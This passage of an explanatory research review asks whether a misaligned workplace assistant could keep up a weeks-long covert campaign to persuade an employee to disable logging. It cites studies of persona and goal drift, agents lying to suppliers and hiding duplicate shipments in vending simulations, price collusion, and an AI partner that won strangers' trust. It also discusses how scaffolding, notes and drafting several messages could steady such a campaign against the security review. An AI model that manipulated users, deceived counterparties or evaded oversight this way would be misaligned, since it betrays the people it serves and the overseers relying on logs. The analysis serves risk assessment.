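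*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer stretches, using 57 donated sessions of real work, most of them programming. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the original session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the cautious manner of an assistant. The researchers also asked each question after filler text of the same length, and defined drift as the filler score minus the score after real work.

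On one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models drifted by 0.30 or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted. Newer models don't reliably drift less. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, GPT-6 drifted by almost nothing, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

Attention decay can't easily explain these results, because the filler was as long as the real session and would have diluted the instructions just as much. Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly instead of building up. Compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older material with a summary when the context window fills up, also made little difference. Over 169 compactions, the average change in drift was 0.03 points, too small to count as a reset or a worsening.

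The size of the effect is uncertain. When Claude Sonnet 5 was tested, the main judge found an average drift of 0.165 across all sessions. But five judge models differed even on whether the average was positive, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. They were more consistent about which models drift more. The 23 models were also continuing a session that a Claude model had produced, so some of them may have been imitating that model's manner.

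Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model in character, while Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions, probably because the two teams measured different things. Models in the long coding sessions still answered correctly when asked who they were, but their willingness to name a favourite language or call some code beautiful changed. Ding and colleagues tried to reproduce this change by adjusting activations along one direction, but failed.

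*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tracked the embeddings of what models wrote in 20-turn debates with each other. When a model debated a copy of itself, its text ended up in a region of embedding space specific to that model, whatever the topic. The same happened when both sides were told simply to discuss the topic. In mixed pairs, the models drew each other away from those regions, though unequally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily pulled. A debate between two models is a poor stand-in for a chat with a person, who is unlikely to take on the model's persona, but the result suggests that an unsteered model drifts in a direction that depends on the model and its partner.

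### Goals

Researchers measure goal drift by what an agent does, since a model's account of its own motives may be wrong. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as reducing portfolio companies' emissions. The agents then came under pressure to pursue profit instead, through news articles and investor emails, but were never ordered to change their goal. The score is the share of the budget that an agent put into stocks that served its goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

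All four models drifted. When the prompt simply stated a profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. The best agent, a scaffolded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues also found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue whatever pattern the context already contained.

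Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models. They replaced the running total with a snapshot at each step, so that an agent that returned to its goal could score zero again:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − R) / T

Here G is the money in stocks that serve the goal, R is the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and T is the total budget. The score runs from 0, when the agent puts everything into stocks that serve the goal, to 1, when it puts everything into stocks that serve the rival goal. Under an explicit prompt, GPT-4o-mini drifted as before, but every newer model, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at practically zero for all 30 steps.

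The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason in writing before they act usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old holdings, although the prompt required them to use the whole budget. Whether models inherited the drift also depended on the setting, and most recovered fully when the task was to order a hospital queue.

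In another experiment, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The emails in the simulation also favoured profit at that stage, so the models' history may not be the only cause. Still, a record of past actions can apparently keep a model pursuing a goal after the instruction to pursue it has been removed. This persistence could equally help or hinder a manipulator.

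Menon and colleagues write that agents' inability to hold a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk of manipulation, which is close to premise 3. Their basic experiment gives this claim little support. The takeovers support it better, but they need a history that has already gone wrong. Both results are also hard to apply to Ines. The agents chose between two sorts of stock, and the right choice was always fairly clear, but Otto would have to judge whether mentioning slow jobs on a Tuesday helps its goal or harms it. An agent could misjudge that without having drifted.

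### Repeating the instruction

Leins and colleagues tested several ways of repeating the instruction to the ADHD student to keep it from fading. Inserting the full persona description during the conversation slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Reminders on a fixed schedule were not consistently better or worse than reminders given only when the judges detected drift.

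A more specific correction worked far better. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a few sentences on what to adjust, which cut the rate of decline by 87%. The average score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. This method also requires monitoring the character against a standard for how it should behave.

Ding and colleagues inserted a single exchange of about 78 tokens, which brought nearly every model close to the top of their scale. This result is less impressive because the exchange told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, and the test then asked about its preferences. On new formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but nothing about the persona worked just as well, so perhaps almost any interruption would have the same effect.

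Some apparent drift also comes from careless scaffolding. Luo and Laban found that simulated clients often slipped into talking like the adviser. When GPT-4o-mini played both roles, human raters found this in 82% of sampled conversations. When the researchers relabelled the history to separate each model's own lines from its partner's, the raters found no cases.

Other remedies need access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues increased the model's attention to its system prompt. Lu and colleagues kept the model's activations from staying below a set floor on the Assistant Axis, which cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Such a floor holds the model to its default character, so a developer could use it against someone who has instructed a model to play a manipulator, but it would not correct a harmful goal that is part of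 the default character.

### From one long conversation to many short ones

Nearly all of these experiments measure one unbroken conversation or task, and *MERIT* (2026), a paper on memory for persuasive dialogue, notes that most persuasion research does the same. The campaign against Ines consists of short contacts with a night between them, which makes the manipulator's task easier.

If Otto and Ines exchange ten messages a day and each day starts in a fresh context window, each conversation ends well before the 28 turns over which the ADHD student faded, let alone the 100 rounds of Lestat. Each new window starts with only the system prompt. The student scored about 27 near the beginning of a conversation and would presumably score about 27 again at the beginning of a new one, however the last one ended. A fresh window is a much stronger remedy than a reminder in mid-conversation, which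 leaves all the earlier text in place.

The company restates the persona every day because it wants a consistent assistant. As long as Otto can pursue its hidden goal as an ordinary, likeable colleague, the company's software supplies the stable persona that premise 2 requires, and Otto doesn't have to arrange it.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, shows how much a persona can depend on that software. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, responded to its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. This happened because the agent's scaffold supplied the persona instructions only at the start of a session, so when a session resumed, the conversation history came back without them. The first suspicion had been that the scaffold's automatic check-ins had gradually crowded the persona out.

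In the experiments that followed, restating the persona on every turn prevented failure in all 20 sessions. Stating it only at the start led to failure in 37 of 40 sessions, and one automatic check-in was about as disruptive as fifteen. When the instructions were restored, the agent resumed the Paul persona in all ten sessions tested. But when the last exchange before the persona instructions disappeared was a rich conversation with a person, the agent continued as Paul in all 20 sessions, so conversation history can sustain a persona for at least one turn.

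Fraile Navarro notes that the check-ins followed one another quickly, which leaves long durations untested. That would be a serious gap if the subject were a person, but waiting a day instead of a second makes no difference if the model and the text in its context window stay the same. A compressed test does leave out anything else that changes between contacts.

A fresh context window helps only if the scaffold doesn't feed old transcripts back in. Some scaffolds do, and then the takeover experiments become relevant. For example, the review team might spend week three sending Otto emails about the importance of logs, and Otto might start recommending more logging. If the whole exchange returns in week four, a model like Qwen3-235B might continue the pattern, whereas GPT-5.1 probably would not. Summaries carry a different risk. *The Horizon Gap* lists compaction among the causes of goal drift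 because it can silently erase material. Stored memories can also alter what a model believes, which is a separate problem from a fading persona.

### Whether Ines would notice

None of these studies asked an unsuspecting person whether anything seemed wrong. Judge models, embeddings and activations can reveal changes that a busy colleague would miss. If Otto has always denied having a favourite programming language and one day admits to liking Python, Ines may well like Otto more. She'd be more likely to notice its answers getting longer. When Ding and colleagues asked four older Claude models for one bare command after a long session, the typical answer was between about 1.5 and 10 times as long as the answer after filler. Rambling from a normally terse assistant would irritate Ines, but she probably wouldn't report it to the security team.

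Even a complete change of character can go unnoticed until the user asks who is speaking. When Fraile Navarro removed the name "Paul" from the user's greeting, the visible failures disappeared, and the agent chatted normally in all ten sessions. When it was then asked directly who was speaking, it identified itself as Claude in all ten.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that assigned characters became more like the ordinary assistant as they faded, including in their manners. These results don't suggest that drift alone would make a modest Otto pushy. It would be far more dangerous for Otto to contradict itself about the reason for the exemption, but that is a failure of memory, which a steady persona wouldn't prevent.

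Emotional conversations are the exception. If Otto tries to manipulate Ines by becoming her confidant, they will have the kind of conversation in which Lu and colleagues saw models move furthest from their default persona and sometimes turn strange or harmful. The models hardly moved in the kind of conversation that a campaign of small requests about data processing would involve. So an unstable persona is a better argument against campaigns that depend on intimacy than against the one Ines faces, though a model that goes wrong in an emotional conversation can do serious harm without any campaign.

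### Goals that come from training

It also matters who supplied the hidden goal. Suppose an outsider gets control of Otto's system prompt and adds a secret instruction to get logging switched off. Like any assigned role, that goal depends on text in the context window, and the model tends to drift back towards its default persona. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned models personas such as villains and vampires, the models refused more harmful requests as the personas faded, until they refused about as many as the same model with no persona. The outsider would have to keep restating the instruction, and a security team could find each restatement.

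Otto's goal in the original case came from training and isn't stated in the context window, so there is no written instruction to lose influence as the conversation grows. The same weights load every morning. If the goal is part of the model's default character, the drift back to that character that undoes an outsider's work would return Otto to its goal, and such a tendency might influence Ines even without a plan. Dassanayake and colleagues are mainly concerned with misaligned models of this sort, but the goal-drift experiments all put the goal in the prompt. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a model instructed to manipulate than about one that training has made manipulative.

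Trained goals may still be unstable. A goal that training produced by accident may be weak, or may appear only in situations that resemble the training tasks, and the results on the Assistant Axis show that a trained character can shift with the subject of conversation. To test whether goals last, researchers could deliberately train a hidden goal into a model, run the model through weeks of ordinary office work with competing pressures, and score its actions as Menon and colleagues did. They would also need a way to distinguish a goal that has faded from one the model is holding back, since either could explain why an assistant says nothing about logging for two weeks.

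## Whether a model holds to one strategy

An assistant can keep its goal and its manner but change its approach every week, so premise 2 lists strategy separately. *The Horizon Gap* defines coherence as acting consistently with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". The plan has to evolve because a manipulator who ignored the target's reactions would soon fail. Strategy inconsistency is a change of approach, between contacts or between runs, that neither the goal nor new evidence explains.

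In week two of the campaign, Otto remarks that logging slows the nightly jobs. In week three, it asks for a two-week exemption. Suppose Ines answers the remark by saying that she once lost a whole weekend because of missing logs. A competent manipulator would adapt by putting off the request and perhaps offering to make the logs smaller. Now suppose she answers "good to know", and Otto opens week three by proposing more detailed logs or asking her to abolish logging altogether. Neither her answer nor Otto's goal explains such a move.

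Someone reading only Otto's messages couldn't always tell adaptation from inconsistency. If two plans are about equally good, a manipulator loses nothing by choosing between them at random, and good poker players vary their play on purpose. So researchers who count changes of approach also need to know the agent's reasons or have a standard for what it should have done.

### Splitting errors into a consistent and a random part

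In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems that go wrong will consistently pursue the wrong goal or behave in ways that serve no goal. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average.

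error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are purely random. For a set of tasks, it is the sum of the variances on each task divided by the total error.

Suppose Otto has four possible messages for the start of week three. It can make the small request, ask for everything, wait, or drop the subject. The small request would serve its goal best, but in ten runs of the same morning, Otto makes the small request four times and asks for everything six times. Its average answer is then (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0).

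Bias² is the squared distance between the two, 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The squared distance from the average is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 for each small request and 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 for each request for everything. Weighting these by how often each kind of request occurs gives a variance of 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48. The total error is 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.2, and the error-incoherence is 0.48 / 1.2 = 0.4. The table adds three other versions of Otto.

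| Small request | Everything | Wait | Drop it | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

The middle two versions are wrong equally often, but the one that spreads its mistakes over three messages has the higher error-incoherence. This calculation uses the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probabilities. Hägele and colleagues use a different measure for their main results, but they found the same patterns with both.

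### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments date from the summer of 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. On all tasks, a larger share of a model's error was random when it reasoned longer or took more actions.

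Hard questions take longer, so difficulty alone might produce this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was markedly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4, perhaps because it lets them catch their own mistakes.

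Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share of errors stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was rather noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their aim at the right point improved faster than their steadiness in moving towards it.

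In their summary, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. If they are right, this gives premise 3 some support, because an assistant with a bad goal would tend to fail at it in different ways from day to day.

### Whether the measure fits a campaign

Critics object that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. In the table, the version of Otto in the last row picks the best message nine times in ten and would be the most dangerous of the four, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. The version in the first row scores zero because it makes the same mistake every time. The ratio describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes. Hägele and colleagues say this themselves, and their summary now refers to incoherence in errors instead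 of incoherence in general. A developer who wanted to use the measure in a safety case would also need the total error.

Another problem is that the tests measure error as departure from the answer the developers intended. A model that hid an unwanted goal during testing would give the intended answers, so its goal would add nothing to the measured bias.

Another objection is that the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers may come from the questions rather than the model. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to more of the options than a short one can, so anyone's answers would vary more after long reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. The experiments therefore show a correlation, but they don't establish that thinking longer makes a model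 erratic.

The dispute about causes may not matter much for Otto. Asking in week three and asking in week five are both defensible, as are other choices, so its choices would probably vary under either explanation. A human manipulator's choices would presumably vary too, yet con artists still manage to defraud people.

The main gap between this research and premise 3 is that Hägele and colleagues measured differences between repeated attempts at a task, while premise 3 requires an agent that changes course within a single attempt. Suppose a hundred copies of Otto each work on a separate copy of Ines. Some appeal to her dislike of slow jobs, others to her impatience with the review team, and each keeps to its approach for six weeks. The variance between runs is high, but every campaign is coherent.

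Even the variance between attempts can be partly reduced. Averaging several answers to the same question cuts the variance in proportion to their number, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with up to 32 answers from o4-mini. They consider this impractical for agents that act in the world, because most actions can't be undone. But a message can be revised or discarded before it is sent, so Otto could draft ten and send the one that most of the drafts resemble.

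### When information arrives in pieces

Research on conversation is a little closer to Otto's situation, because a model has to stay on course as new information comes in. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with the instructions either complete in one message or spread over several. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. Models that went wrong early in a conversation tended not to recover.

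Most of the loss was in reliability. *SeDT* (2026), which summarises these results, reports that aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Aptitude is roughly how well a model does in its better runs, and unreliability is the gap between its better and worse runs. The models could still do the tasks, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) still found the problem when it repeated the test on ten models, this time with a system that retrieves documents for the model to answer from. Unreliability rose in all ten, by 5.1 to 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, while the best runs stayed about as good as before. Without the documents, the best runs got worse and unreliability hardly changed. How a model fails evidently depends a good deal on the software around it.

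Training also seems able to fix much of this weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report that even frontier models do worse when instructions come in pieces. But when they trained small models to imitate the answers those same models gave to the complete instruction, the models returned to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. A weakness that a small training run can mostly remove is a poor basis for a long-lived safety argument.

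How much of this applies to Otto depends on why the models get lost. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. Otto doesn't have to infer its own goal, but it does have to infer what Ines cares about from remarks she makes over time. Suppose it decides in week one that she cares about machine time, when she actually fears being blamed if something breaks. A model that didn't recover from wrong turns would keep telling her about saved hours until she refused, and it would fail because it held to one strategy.

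### A simulated year in business

Researchers have to let an agent run for a long time to see whether it keeps to one strategy. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, does this with a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which an agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. The agent ordered stock from wholesalers by email, set prices and arranged for someone to fill the machine. These tasks are easy on any given day. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

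Every model failed in some of its runs. Some agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and others got into what Backlund and Petersson call meltdown loops. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its goods as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and announced that the business was closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Yet the same model had the highest average net worth, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its best run, it followed the same routine throughout. o3-mini was less steady and spent long stretches just waiting for the next day.

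The breakdowns had no clear relation to when the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that limited memory was the cause. In early 2025, then, there was decent evidence for premise 3 as it applies to strategy. Models could hold to one strategy for months in some runs, but not reliably.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent has to keep going for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, deliveries run late and customers demand refunds. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

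Part of the improvement may come from better tools, since the new version has proper notes and reminders. But every model has the same tools, and Grok 4.3 made only $35 with them. Money is also an imperfect measure of coherence, because hard bargaining also raises earnings. Claude Fable 5.1, which shared the lead in Epoch AI's first test of realistic work, made $5,422, about a third of Astra's total.

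Models look less capable in a newer and larger simulation. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put each of five models in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, in three separate runs. The machines stood in factories, offices, housing blocks and other places with different customers, and all drew on one warehouse. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that estimates demand from the past 30 days and restocks every week by fixed rules. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three runs, with average final assets of 309,000 yuan against 211,000. The other four models did worse than the program in every run.

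All 15 runs made money, so nothing like the old meltdowns ruined any of them. Some models were still erratic. Kimi K3's results varied between runs by about 46% of their average, compared with about 11% for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Every run began in the same simulated world, so the differences came from the models' choices and the sales that followed.

Most of the individual mistakes that Shi and colleagues describe are of another kind. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. It noticed the rejection and sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it tried the same four impossible shipments and corrected them the same way. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in five weeks. It ordered 80 more units of one product even though it already had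 2,158 and had sold none in that time. Shi and colleagues present these mistakes as illustrations and don't know how common they are.

Premise 3 implies that an agent will drift from its plan, but these agents kept to their plans even after seeing evidence against them. A campaign could also fail that way, for example if Otto kept mentioning slow jobs to a woman who had told it twice that she didn't mind them. But a manipulator that repeats itself is still pursuing a goal, and a little repetition is unlikely to alarm anyone.

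### Lies told to suppliers

Vending-Bench also shows models deceiving someone over a long period to reach a goal, without being told to. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its last distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower prices. It also said it had dealt with that distributor for months, though it had been only three weeks. On day 6 of another run, it quoted a new supplier a discount that another supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched it.

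Otto's account of the exemption has to stay consistent for weeks, while an invented price only has to hold up for one negotiation. Grok 4.7 came closer to long-running deception. When suppliers sent the same shipment twice by mistake, it kept quiet and wrote in its notes that this was its policy. A written policy can carry over from one conversation to the next, so the concealment doesn't depend on the model making the same choice each time.

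Simulations with several competing agents show how hard it is to tell whether a model has lost track of its strategy or is following a deceptive one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that rival machines agree on a minimum price and soon sold below it. The model may have lost track of the agreement, or it may have planned to undercut its rivals from the beginning. The sales figures would look the same either way, so only its reasoning or notes could show which happened.

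### Agents with real customers

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a model run a small shop for real customers over several weeks. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could find suppliers, handle requests and manage stock, but that it lost money in the first phase because its mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. The second phase went better, but it used a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles, all introduced together, so it is impossible to say which of them helped.

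The discounts show that the people an agent deals with can also influence it. A simulated customer either buys or doesn't, but a real one haggles, and an agent that tends to accommodate people may give up its own plan. Ines could gradually lead Otto to abandon its plan in the same way, without knowing that Otto had one, just by praising the logs every few days.

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of real cafes, stores and radio stations. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) proposes turning the records of these businesses into repeatable tests. These records could be more useful than any simulation for judging premise 3, because they cover dealings with regular customers who remember what the agent told them last month.

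### From vending machines to Ines

The best models of late 2026 keep a business intact through a simulated year and thousands of messages, while the campaign against Ines needs 42 contacts. It is therefore no longer reasonable to claim in general that these models can't hold to a strategy for weeks, though the early breakdowns once made it reasonable to say that of every model.

Mistakes are easier to recover from when running a vending machine than when manipulating a person, though. One foolish week costs the business roughly a fiftieth of its yearly sales, which the agent can make up, but one message asking Ines to abolish logging could end the campaign. If a supplier catches the agent lying, it can write to another supplier, whereas Otto can't replace Ines, and she may tell the review team. The agent also gets sales figures every morning, while the campaign depends on judgement calls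 with slow feedback, at which METR's tests suggest models remain weaker. A developer could therefore still argue that Otto would probably make a campaign-ending mistake within six weeks. This claim about error rates is much weaker than the claim that Otto couldn't follow a plan.

The vending agents also had the advantage that AutoVend carries the conversation history over from day to day, so a model can see what it decided yesterday and why. Otto starts each morning with a fresh context window and has to remake any decision missing from its notes. The variance that Hägele and colleagues measured between runs then becomes a danger within a single campaign. If Otto has a 90% chance of choosing to wait each morning, it has about a 35% chance of getting through ten working days without asking too soon.

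A model can make some choices consistently without any help. Opus 5.5 considered joining a price cartel about thirty times in its games against other agents and refused every time. The timing of a request is much less clear-cut, and Otto could easily decide it differently on Tuesday than on Monday. But a one-line instruction in its notes to wait until week five would remove the need to decide.

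## Whether external memory and scaffolding can supply the plan

Premise 4 is that nothing outside the model supplies the stable goal, persona, strategy and facts that a campaign needs. The obvious objection is that software can supply them. Otto forgets everything overnight, but the scaffold around it can retain information, and Ines interacts with the combined system.

*The Horizon Gap* distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. The number of steps belongs to the task, the size of the context window belongs to the model, and long-term memory belongs to the system. A model with a small context window can therefore complete a very long task if its scaffold keeps good notes. According to the survey, researchers repeatedly find that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, but it is still unclear how much of the ability comes from the model and how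 much from the scaffold.

### What each part of a scaffold supplies

Facts are the easiest thing for a scaffold to supply. The simplest scaffold puts a summary of each conversation at the top of the next one. Larger systems also keep the old messages and search them. When Ines mentions the nightly jobs, the scaffold looks for stored passages with similar words or a similar meaning and adds the best matches to the context window. In week four, such a search would bring back what Otto told her about slow jobs in week two, so Otto's report could agree with it.

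The persona description that the company restates every day already takes care of character.

The scaffold can store the strategy as a written agenda. The agenda might have one line for each week and a condition for moving on, such as making the next request only after Ines has agreed to the previous one.

A model produces nothing until a program calls it, so timing messages requires a scheduler. The scheduler can start a run on a chosen date or after several days of silence. Otto could partly do without one, since its data-processing work gives it a reason to write to Ines most days.

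### A week of messages from an AI partner

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues found that a system with all four parts won the trust of strangers over a week. They study romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. Their experiment imitated only the friendly part and ended with a harmless request.

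Thirty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, began the main study, and 22 finished it. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each of them messaged a person and an AI system on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and thought both were people. The conversations stayed platonic. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers monitored the chats for signs of distress and told everyone the truth at the end.

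Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI partner's messages, and GPT-4o wrote the summaries. Each morning, the scaffold built a new prompt from the character's biography, that day's agenda, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. Other parts of the scaffold made the timing and style of replies more human, and controlled whether the AI partner wrote first after a long silence.

In questionnaires at the end of the week, participants reported more overall trust in the AI than in their human partners (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand if people trusted both equally). They also reported more emotional trust in the AI and a stronger sense of connection with it. Their reliability ratings also favored the AI, but chance could more easily explain that difference. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless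 app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%.

The AI did this without perfect coherence. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and participants accepted an apology for being forgetful. Premise 2 should therefore be qualified, because people forgive some lapses, at least from someone they like. Ines would probably forgive Otto for forgetting her joke about the review team, but perhaps not for contradicting itself about the exemption.

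After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since nearly all the participants who had doubts during the week had talked themselves out of them. Otto wouldn't need to pass as human, because Ines knows it is an AI. It would only have to hide its goal.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

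The result on compliance is less firm than the one on trust. Of the 22 participants, about ten (46%) installed the app for the AI partner and four (18%) for the human. Everyone had both partners, so a fair test counts only the people who installed one partner's app and refused the other's. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, the split is six to zero and the p-value is about 0.03. If none of them did, the split is ten to four and the p-value is about 0.18.

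The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Following its agenda, the AI had brought up the app on day five, two days before the request. Some of the gap may come from the difference in apps or from this preparation.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to lack of time or interest and report that no one was harmed. But a campaign has to keep its target interested, and the analysis leaves out the people who lost interest. Those who stayed had agreed to write for 15 minutes a day, whereas the target of a real campaign can stop replying.

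The human partners were a weak baseline because they had six hours of training and did the job as part of their regular work, while real scammers have months of practice. The experiment shows that an AI can outdo briefly trained beginners at making friends by text, which is still more than one would expect from premise 3.

A week is also much shorter than six weeks. By the last morning, the scaffold had only six daily summaries to load, and few of the facts in them had had time to go out of date. On the other hand, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and late-2026 models are far better at long tasks, so it would be odd to assume that a newer model in the same scaffold would lose coherence in week two.

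The most important limit for premise 4 is that people wrote the agenda. Gressel and colleagues based it on real scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, and it gave the AI a purpose for each day. The experiment had no group in which the AI planned its own week.

### Playbooks and handovers in human campaigns

Human manipulators often don't write their own plans either. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most of the 115 low-level workers were survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 insiders had held senior or specialised posts. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did scripted early-stage work, finding targets and building trust. When a target was ready, they passed the conversation to senior staff, who handled the decisive financial stage. Such handovers were described by 127 of the 145 insiders.

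Most of these workers had no experience of fraud when they started. They kept a campaign going for weeks because they had a playbook, a character to play and a file on the target. The industry's existence shows that a campaign doesn't need one mind that remembers everything and understands the whole plan. By one estimate, more than $75 billion in stolen money passed through the industry's accounts in four years.

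The same division of labour counts against the reply in one respect. The syndicates had scripts for everything up to the request for money, when they brought in their most skilled people. Insiders said this stage requires improvising and closely reading how the target feels, and that a mistake there can waste weeks of work. With Ines, the equivalent moment is the change request in week six, when she might hesitate or ask something that no agenda covers.

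All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from mid-2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT at work every day, for example to translate. None described a fully automated scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because coerced workers were still cheaper than a model. The absence of fully automated scams in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that models couldn't run them.

### Following a plan and making one

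Premise 4 fails if a criminal uses a model to manipulate someone, because the criminal supplies the plan. A misaligned model without a human accomplice has nobody to supply one. The table compares what the AI partner in the experiment received with what Otto would have.

| What a campaign needs | AI partner in the experiment | Otto |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Daily summaries and recent messages | The company's notes and message history |
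| Persona | The researchers' biography of the character | The company's standing instructions |
| Strategy | The researchers' seven-day agenda | An agenda that Otto must write itself |
| Timing | The scaffold's scheduler | Mostly the rhythm of its daily work |

The company unwittingly gives Otto three of the four, so premise 4 comes down to strategy.

A system can be good at carrying out each day's item on an agenda and still be bad at making the agenda, which requires choosing steps that Ines will accept one at a time, ordering them so that they lead to the goal, and changing them when she surprises it. *The Horizon Gap* describes a project called Plan-and-Act, whose developers trained one model to plan and another to carry out the plans, because ordinary training doesn't specifically teach language models to plan accurately. Another project, PIVOT, started from the finding that plans written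 before any contact with the environment routinely break constraints or contain impossible steps, and that these problems appear only when an agent tries the plans.

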